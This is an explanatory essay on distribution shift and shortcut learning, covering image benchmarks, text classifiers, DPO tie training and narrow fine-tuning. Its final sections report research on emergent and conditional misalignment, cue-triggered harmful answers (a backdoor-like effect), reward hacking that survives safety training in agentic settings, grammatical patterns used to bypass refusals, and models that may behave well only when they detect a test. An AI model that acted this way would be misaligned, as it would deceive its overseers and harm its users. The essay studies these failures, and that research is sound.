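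Terra Incognita, the wildlife-camera dataset, also accounts for much of the shortfall. On the other four datasets, CLIPood averaged 66.4% on out-of-pretraining images, fairly close to the upper bound of 74.0%. On Terra Incognita, the best method reached 24.9%, while a model trained on some images from the same camera reached 83.2%. So the animals were recognisable, but the networks had not learned to recognise them there from web images or from other cameras' photographs. This is the best evidence in the study that new contexts remain a problem after large-scale pretraining.

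### Why these methods beat ERM

CORAL was still slightly behind ERM here, which is consistent with DomainBed's original result, in which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found no method more than about a point ahead of ERM. The methods that did much better, including CLIPood with its lead of more than 10 points, stay close to the pretrained weights or features, or average the weights over training.

ERM was also a weak baseline. It averaged 65.5% over all the test images, compared with 71.5% for CLIP without any fine-tuning, so fine-tuning the whole network lowered accuracy overall. On PACS, ERM scored 85.2%. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* reports 96.7% on PACS for a CLIP model of the same size when ERM trained only a new last layer and the rest stayed frozen, about the same as CLIPood's 96.8%. The comparison is rough because the two studies probably used CLIP models with different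 training data. Still, most of CLIPood's advantage on PACS may come from avoiding damage to the pretrained features, and freezing them is a simpler way to do that.

### PACS no longer tests an unseen context

The frozen-feature experiments in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* compare ordinary ERM with domain-informed ERM, in which the classifier also receives a description $m_d$ of the domain $d$:

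$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \sum_{d} \frac{1}{D\,n_d} \sum_{(x,y) \in S_d} \ell(f_\theta(x, m_d), y).$$

$D$ is the number of training domains, $S_d$ is the set of training examples from domain $d$, and $n_d$ is the size of $S_d$. For PACS, $m_d$ is a phrase such as "a pencil sketch", which a language model turns into numbers. The table gives average accuracy when each style in turn is held out. The DINO models learn from images without captions.

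| Frozen network | ERM | Domain-informed ERM |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, small | 87.63 | 89.04 |
| DINOv2, large | 96.08 | 96.34 |
| DINOv3, small | 91.67 | 93.30 |
| DINOv3, base | 91.33 | 94.03 |
| DINOv3, large | 95.40 | 96.20 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 94.98 | 95.37 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 98.59 | 98.59 |

The description helped smaller networks more, except for the base DINOv3 model, and made no difference to the largest CLIP model. A one-dimensional example from the paper explains why. In one domain, inputs lie between 0 and 2 and the label changes at 1. In the other, they lie between 4 and 6 and the label changes at 5. A linear classifier has only one threshold, so it gets a quarter of the answers wrong if the domains are equally common. Supplying the domain as an extra input fixes this. A more flexible classifier can work out the domain without having it supplied, just as a large network can detect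 that an image is a sketch.

A description of the domain helps much more when the correct answer itself depends on the domain. On sentences whose emotional tone people had rated differently, a description of the rater raised accuracy from 49.1% to 90.5%. On product reviews, giving the classifier other reviews by the same person raised accuracy only from 72.2% to 73.4%.

Accuracy on PACS has reached 98.59%, so even a perfect method could gain only 1.4 points. The held-out style is also new only to the last layer. OpenAI hasn't published CLIP's training data, but LAION is a reasonable guide to what such collections contain, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues found at least 16 million renditions in a deduplicated version of it. PACS, by comparison, has 3,929 sketches. A high score on those sketches now mostly shows that a linear classifier can separate dogs from guitars using features from a network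 that has probably already trained on sketches of both.

### Do vision-language models still use background shortcuts?

Web data contain their own spurious correlations, such as the carton watermark that misled both CLIP and ImageNet models. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) tested OpenAI's CLIP on Waterbirds and found that it recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water but only 70.1% of those on land. *Spurious Feature Eraser* (2024) reports that when CLIP had to tell spiders from crabs, it correctly classified only 42% of spiders on beaches. That is worse than guessing, as we would expect if CLIP treated a beach as evidence for a crab.

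Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) built a larger test called CounterAnimal in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*. They collected animal photographs from iNaturalist, labelled the backgrounds by hand, and ran a CLIP model on the photographs. For each animal on which the model's accuracy varied by more than 5 points between backgrounds, they kept the photographs with the highest-accuracy background and those with the lowest. CounterAnimal contains 13,100 photographs of 45 kinds of animal. For example, the CLIP model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% on grass. The table shows how other models did when choosing among ImageNet's 1,000 labels.

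| Model | Training data | Easier background | Harder background | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION, 400 million | 73.1 | 52.2 | 20.9 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION, 2 billion | 73.2 | 53.2 | 20.0 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | DFN, 2 billion, filtered for quality | 85.0 | 70.6 | 14.4 |
| CLIP ViT-bigG/14 (much larger) | LAION, 2 billion | 87.6 | 77.0 | 10.6 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.0 | 75.0 | 10.0 |
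| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.1 | 81.5 | 7.7 |

Five times as much data of the same kind reduced the drop by only about a point. Better data reduced it by nearly 6 points, and a much larger network reduced it by more than 9. *From What to How* (2025) supports the result for network size with a different method. It traced over 220 failures, of four recurring kinds, to individual components inside CLIP models. Larger models were consistently better at distinguishing real members of a class from images that only contained a misleading cue.

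Wang and colleagues also conclude that ImageNet models are more robust than CLIP to these backgrounds. The comparison favours the ImageNet models, because the test consists of the animals and backgrounds on which a CLIP model did worst. They had also trained on the test's 1,000 categories, whereas CLIP was used without fine-tuning. However, the ImageNet models' accuracy dropped too, by 8 to 20 points. Either the same backgrounds mislead them, or the photographs are harder for other reasons, such as how well the animal stands out. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) likewise argues that a fall in accuracy on CounterAnimal doesn't prove reliance on the background. It introduces COVAR, a test with controlled variants of images, and a way to measure which regions of an image affect the answer.

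Chatbots that can process images had smaller drops in percentage points, but LLaVA 1.5 lost a larger share of its correct answers than OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 did. With 20 labels to choose from, LLaVA scored 40.1% on the easier backgrounds and 30.1% on the harder ones, losing a quarter of its correct answers. CLIP lost 18% in the 1,000-label test. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may do considerably better.

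Even with better features, a model still needs to find the right object. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) used a segmentation model to cut each object out of its background before classifying it. On generated images with unusual backgrounds, accuracy was 78.5% using this method with SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, compared with 73.3% for LLaVA 1.5. On UrbanCars, accuracy reached 100% in some cases. But some of the experiments used the correct label to choose which cut-out to classify, so those results show what the features could support rather than what a working system would achieve.

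### Pretraining compared with specialised methods

The next table compares the gains. It reports worst-group accuracy for broken correlations and average accuracy over held-out domains for new contexts. The from-scratch scores come from Li, Kumar and Pathak's study of generative classifiers and the matching pretrained scores come from SubpopBench, so those two rows are only approximate.

| Shift | Change | Before | After |
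|---|---|---|---|
| Broken correlation, Waterbirds | ERM from scratch → ERM pretrained on ImageNet | 32.2 | 69.1 |
| Broken correlation, CelebA | ERM from scratch → ERM pretrained on ImageNet | 50.5 | 57.6 |
| Broken correlation, Waterbirds | ERM → GroupDRO | 63.7 | 91.4 |
| Broken correlation, CelebA | ERM → GroupDRO | 47.8 | 88.9 |
| New context, PACS | ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet → frozen CLIP ViT-L/14 | 85.7 | 98.6 |
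| New context, five datasets | ERM → CORAL, both from CLIP | 65.5 | 65.0 |
| New context, five datasets | ERM → CLIPood, both from CLIP | 65.5 | 78.1 |

Pretraining and methods that preserve it account for nearly all of the progress on new contexts, but group labels usually help more when a correlation breaks. The exception is Waterbirds, where pretraining raised worst-group accuracy by about 37 points. This need not conflict with Cohen-Wang and colleagues' finding, which is about effective robustness and so excludes any gain that higher ordinary accuracy would predict. Waterbirds has fewer than 5,000 training images, so a network that starts with good bird features is better at recognising birds on any background. Pretraining helped much less on CelebA, which has over 160,000 training images, enough for a network to learn about hair from scratch.

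Cohen-Wang and colleagues combined pretraining with deep feature reweighting on satellite images, where the test images were from later years and some regions were rare in training. Each method alone improved effective robustness in the worst region, and using both improved it most. The two methods corrected mostly different images, which is good evidence that they fix different problems.

Pretraining can also make it easier to remove a correlation from the training data, because a pretrained model needs fewer examples. For the CelebA hair-colour task, Cohen-Wang and colleagues edited 32 photographs of women to make a second version of each with the opposite hair colour. A CLIP model fine-tuned on these 64 images was accurate and had high effective robustness, whereas the same model fine-tuned on all of CelebA had very little. The model fine-tuned on the 64 images also worked on men, although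 none of those images showed men. Networks trained from scratch on such pairs also became robust, but needed many more pairs to become accurate. Because the two images in a pair differ only in hair colour, the pairs also balance attributes that nobody labelled, but a model could learn to use traces left by the editing as a new shortcut.

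## Does the contrast hold for language models?

The contrast holds only in part. Shortcuts work in text much as they do in images, and researchers have measured them in controlled experiments. Context shift is harder to identify, because a model trained on much of the web has probably already processed almost any setting in some form. When a setting is new, it is usually missing only from the later training that shapes the model's behaviour. No controlled experiment described here tests the same language model on both kinds of shift with the same task, so the claim that new contexts are harder for these models relies on analogy with images.

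A shortcut in text can be a word, a format or the length of an answer. A context shift is a change to a new kind of task, user or setting in which developers expect trained behaviour to persist. For example, a model might learn to refuse dangerous requests in chat and then work as an agent that uses software tools.

Early work concentrated on words. In *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023) studied two tasks in which no single word should reveal the answer, such as deciding whether two questions are duplicates. They reweighted the training examples to weaken thousands of correlations between words and labels. The trained models still showed strong signs of the bias, and bias from two-word phrases got worse. More recent work has found shortcuts in sentence structure. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) showed that models had learned to associate grammatical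 patterns with subject areas, and that this could be used to bypass refusals in GPT-4o and a smaller open model. Invariant risk minimisation reduced reliance on text shortcuts in the earlier experiments on reviews and biographies.

### Which of two features does a classifier follow?

Suppose all the code in a training set contains Spanish text and all the prose is in English. A classifier trained to separate the two could learn to detect either the language or the presence of code. Testing it on Spanish prose and English code shows which one it learned. In this broken-pairing test, the pairing had no exceptions in training, but the classifier has seen both languages and both kinds of text.

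In one set of experiments, researchers ran this test on 37 features, including language, tone, hedging, lying and the presence of a particular emoji. A language model wrote passages with each combination of two features, and another model checked them. The researchers then trained classifiers based on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on 663 pairs of features. They ran each pair with the correlation in both directions, which made 1,326 comparisons.

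They scored each contest by the average log-odds, over the two held-out combinations, with which the classifier followed feature $A$ instead of $B$. A single number per feature, its strength $s$, predicted most of the results:

$$\Delta(A, B) \approx s_A - s_B.$$

The strengths work like chess ratings. Strengths fitted without a given pair predicted that pair's winner 92.4% of the time when the experimenters fine-tuned the whole model, and 96.5% of the time when the classifier was a linear probe, which reads the model's internal activations without changing it.

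For the probe, there is a simple explanation. Suppose a passage's average activations are $m \pm u \pm v$, where $u$ represents language and $v$ represents code. Spanish code is at $m + u + v$ and English prose at $m - u - v$, so the probe points along $u + v$. Relative to the midpoint, Spanish prose then scores

$$(u + v) \cdot (u - v) = \lVert u \rVert^2 - \lVert v \rVert^2,$$

and the probe follows whichever feature changes the activations more. This explains fine-tuning less well, and the two methods' rankings agreed only moderately.

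Language was among the strongest features. Lying, sycophancy and harmfulness were among the weakest, which is a problem for anyone training a classifier to detect them. In one case, the training data paired emotional writing with lies and flat writing with truthful passages. The fine-tuned classifier then confidently labelled an emotional but truthful passage as a lie, and a flat passage in which every sentence was false as truthful.

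Exceptions helped, as they do with images, but the effect depended on their number rather than their share of the data. Adding a third combination to the training set, labelled by the weaker feature, corrected predictions on the fourth in 69% of cases. This mostly failed when one feature was much stronger than the other, and most of the failures involved safety-related features such as lying. Naming the intended feature in the prompt also helped fine-tuned classifiers, but not probes.

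The ranking was similar in models of up to 32 billion parameters. Harmfulness became more competitive in a 27-billion-parameter model, so size may help with some features. However, the passages are artificial, and AI tools ran much of the work. The lead experimenter thought it more likely than not that at least one conclusion was wrong, but gave the overall story about an 80% chance of being right.

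### More preference data and the same shortcut

Developers often train chatbots on pairs of responses to the same prompt, labelled to show which one people preferred. If people tend to prefer longer answers, the model can learn to use length as a proxy for quality. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) analyses this problem in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model directly on such pairs.

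In their simplified model, each response has a list of features $\phi$. $\Delta\phi$ is the preferred response's features minus the other's, and $\theta$ is the change in the feature weights during training. The loss on a pair is

$$-\log \sigma(\beta\,\theta \cdot \Delta\phi), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}},$$

where $\beta$ is a constant. As long as the scores stay small, the best weights approximately satisfy

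$$\Sigma\,\theta = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mu,$$

where $\mu$ is the average of $\Delta\phi$ and $\Sigma$ is the average of $\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^\top$.

A simple example with invented numbers has one core feature, accuracy, and one spurious feature, length. The average difference is 0.1 for accuracy and 0.08 for length, the average squares are both 1, and the average product is 0.5. Solving the equation gives length half as much weight as accuracy. The number of training pairs doesn't appear in the equation, so more data from the same source only brings the model closer to this solution. The weight on length would be zero only by coincidence.

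As a remedy, Moya and colleagues propose adding ties, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ in other ways, and labelling the winner at random. If the model prefers one response by a margin $m$, the two possible labels together give a loss of $-\log\sigma(m) - \log\sigma(-m)$, which is lowest at $m = 0$. The core features are equal, so training can reduce the margin only by reducing the spurious weights. Suppose a quarter of the pairs in the example are ties. If length varies as much in the ties as in ordinary pairs, the weight on length falls from 50% to 32% of the weight on accuracy. If the average squared difference in length is five times as large in the ties, the weight falls to 13%.

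Experiments with a neural network matched the theory. When the correlation reversed, the network chose the better option about 25% of the time, whether it had trained on 2,000 pairs or 128,000. When ties made up a quarter of the data, accuracy reached about 70% once the training set was large enough.

Moya and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, to choose between invented hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, but details such as lobby size and number of employees correlated almost perfectly with quality in training. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

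| Training data | Correlation kept | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 92 | 74 | 64 |
| With ties that differ little in spurious features | 91 | 82 | 77 |
| With ties that differ a lot in spurious features | 92 | 83 | 87 |

Ties also add training data, and the middle row controls for this. Both kinds of tie added the same amount of data, but the ties with more contrast helped more when the correlation reversed.

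The last model did better with a reversed correlation than with none, probably because reversal lowers the better hotel's lead by a predictable amount, which doesn't change the choice if the spurious weights are small enough. With no correlation, random details can still change a close decision. As in the earlier constructed example with many context features, a misleading feature isn't always worse than an uninformative one.

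Tie training can be done without a list of the shortcuts, but someone must judge that two responses are equally good. In a discussion of the method, *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a commenter pointed out that annotators can judge only whether a response looks good after careful inspection. The researchers agreed that ties can't correct errors in that judgement, though they can reduce reliance on cruder signs of quality. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) tries to make the method more efficient by choosing the most useful ties from a fixed pool.

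These results concern correlation shift. Ties reduce the weight on features that vary between the tied responses, so they give no direct evidence about features that never vary in training. Moya and colleagues' bound for finite data also assumes that features don't vary much more in deployment than in training, and a new context could easily break that assumption.

### Does scale remove causal confusion?

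More varied data might help even if more data of the same kind doesn't. Researchers debated this in 2022, when many people expected larger models trained on more text to lead to general intelligence. Sceptics argued that such models would suffer from causal confusion: they would mistake correlations for causes and then fail when the correlations changed.

Their example was shorts and ice cream. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people in shorts buy ice cream 90% of the time when it is sunny and 10% when it isn't. If it is sunny on 80% of the occasions when people in the training data wear shorts, a model that isn't given the weather will predict a purchase 74% of the time. In a town where it is sunny on only 30% of those occasions, the right prediction is 34%. Adding some data from that town to the training data hardly changes the model's prediction. The model needs the weather, a label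 for the town, or a training mix that matches the town.

The sceptics thought the problem would be worse when a model trained to predict has to act. A model could predict ice cream sales well from what people were wearing, but persuading people to wear shorts wouldn't sell more ice cream.

Supporters of scaling had several replies:

- Web text contains many explanations of causes, from tides to clinical trials, so a model can learn causal facts without running experiments. People learn much of their science this way too.
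- Pretrained networks may already contain the right features, in which case a little further training could make the model use them. Deep feature reweighting had just shown this for images.
- A larger model may find that true causal structure explains the data more compactly than many separate correlations do.

The sceptics accepted that models would learn to discuss causes but doubted that the models would apply this knowledge reliably in unfamiliar situations. They considered further training the most important open question.

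Much of the argument depends on what the model can infer from its input. Text often contains clues about its source, and a large model can use them in place of a label for the town. The PACS experiments support this by analogy, since a description of the image style helped small networks more than large ones.

Language models have become far more capable since 2022, so causal confusion has limited their competence less than some readers of the argument might have expected. The sceptics themselves had thought it more likely to stop models from reasoning with human concepts than to limit their competence. Current models are also trained with reinforcement learning on tasks, so their success doesn't show what static text alone can achieve. Moya and colleagues' results support the narrower point that more data with the same correlations leaves the shortcut in place.

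### Training that fits two behaviours

Another set of experiments comes closer to context shift. It used pairs of behaviours that agree on every training prompt but differ on the test prompts. For example, a model might answer in the language a tag specifies, or it might always answer in English. If every training prompt has the tag "English", both behaviours fit the training data perfectly.

The models, mostly from the Qwen family, followed the tags before the experimenters trained them further. This training used prompts where the models already behaved as required, usually with answers written by another model. The table shows what happened when the instruction changed.

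| Instruction in training | Instruction at test | Behaviour after training |
|---|---|---|
| Answer in English | Answer in Spanish | Answers in English |
| Answer in Spanish | Answer in English | Follows the instruction |
| Answer in English, French or German | Answer in Spanish | Follows the instruction |
| Answer in English, British English or Scottish English | Answer in Spanish | Answers in English |
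| Mention plants | Mention animals | Mentions plants |
| Mention elephants | Mention cats | Follows the instruction |

The tag "Spanish" is new to this stage of training, but the model could already follow it. The model learned the right behaviour in pretraining and lost it in further training, much as fine-tuning CLIP lowered its accuracy in new domains. The failure therefore differs from that of a network with no evidence about snow or a ship's deck.

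A constructed example shows one way this can happen. Let a model's output be $a + bf$, where $f$ is 1 for an English tag and $-1$ for a Spanish one. At first $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, so the output follows the tag. If every training prompt has $f = 1$ and a target of 1, the loss is already zero and plain gradient descent changes nothing. With a small penalty on large weights, training moves towards $a = b = 0.5$, which still gives 1 for English. The output for Spanish moves from $-1$ to 0, so the model no longer follows the tag.

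The experimenters doubted that this explanation was complete, because other unused abilities mostly survived. They tightened their checks after a reader suggested that the training might simply damage instruction-following, and their main conclusions still held. They found no general rule for when a behaviour would spread, and the results for plants and elephants suggest that a simple one may not exist.

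Varying the tags in training made a clear difference, as a model that had to choose between three languages usually kept using the tag. In Madan and colleagues' rooms, varied materials instead taught networks to ignore the material. In both cases, training did little to teach a network how to correctly treat a feature that never varied.

### Misbehaviour that returns in its old context

Safety training has to work in situations that developers didn't test. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) examines a case in which it seems to work but doesn't fully. Earlier research had shown that a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code without warning the user, can start to give harmful or deceptive answers on unrelated subjects. The paper tests three ways to prevent or repair this effect, called emergent misalignment: mixing in ordinary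 data, training on ordinary data afterwards, and changing the training prompts so that the bad behaviour seems acceptable.

They asked each model eight open-ended questions, such as how to make money quickly. They then repeated the questions with a cue from the training data, such as an instruction to format the answer as Python code. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers.

| Model and training | Standard prompts | Prompts with a training cue |
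|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary chat | Below 0.4 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4.1, same mixture | Below 2.1 | 31.2 |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | Near 0 | 7.1 |
| GPT-4o, insecure code followed by 10,000 ordinary chats | Near 0 | 0.41 |

Mixing in ordinary data made the standard test miss much of the problem. Training on ordinary data afterwards worked far better. The remaining misaligned answers were rare and came mostly from two of the eight questions.

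The cue can be a subject instead of a format. In another experiment, GPT-4o was trained on recipes, and only the fish recipes contained poison. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, the model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip.

Changing the training prompts had the least predictable effects. After training on one dataset, GPT-4.1 identified itself as Hitler in 31% of answers when a question used a particular format. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the training with an added instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. The model then identified as Hitler nearly always when that instruction was present at test time and almost never when it was absent. An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also triggered the behaviour in many cases.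 A different training instruction was much safer, and only close paraphrases of it brought the behaviour back.

In these small fine-tuning experiments, the models answered the standard questions well, even though those questions were unlike the insecure code. The failures occurred when the prompt resembled the bad training data. The results are better described as a learned correlation between context and behaviour, with the Python format or the fish as the cue, than as evidence that new contexts are harmful. To a developer who doesn't know about the cue, though, the result looks like a context shift, because a model that passed its tests behaves differently in a new setting.

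Dubiński and colleagues also point to a more realistic case from Anthropic. MacDiarmid and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model, which learned to exploit flaws in how its tasks were graded. Safety training on chat-like prompts then removed misaligned behaviour from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model acted as an agent. This fits the idea that safety training in one context may not carry over to another. However, the agent tests were probably closer to the tasks on which the model had learned to misbehave.

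### How far does narrow training spread?

One proposed explanation is that training on a narrow set of situations changes behaviour only in those situations. *Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift* treats a language model as a mixture of policies, each with its own behaviour in each setting. Further training may then change which policy the model expresses without changing the policies themselves. To demonstrate this, the researchers built a model with such a mixture and gave it two sets of questions that were identical except for their marker phrases. Reinforcement learning on either set drove performance on the other to zero.

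The experimenters designed the model to fail this way, so the result shows only that such a failure is possible. Ordinary training data can also encourage it. *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* warns that a fixed system prompt, format or repeated phrase can make a model learn a behaviour only for prompts with that feature.

In a more speculative version of the proposal, a model could learn to recognise its developer's training tasks. If the developer added new tasks to fix a failure, the model might learn to recognise those too and still behave badly elsewhere. Dates, software versions and other signs of time could help it tell training tasks from other tasks. The constructed models give only limited support for this possibility.

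There is also evidence that narrow training spreads too far. Emergent misalignment is one example, and *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors* reports others in which a very narrow set of examples changed behaviour well outside its subject. In *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, training on political conversations had less effect on questions further from the training topics, but still influenced other tasks. So narrow training can leave behaviour tied to the training setting or change it in unintended settings, and the language-tag experiments suggest that small details of the prompts can determine which happens.

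A language model may be able to detect that it is being tested, which would make testing a context of its own. If the model's good behaviour depends on signs of a test, those signs are a shortcut that may be missing in deployment. More tests of the same kind would not reveal this dependence.
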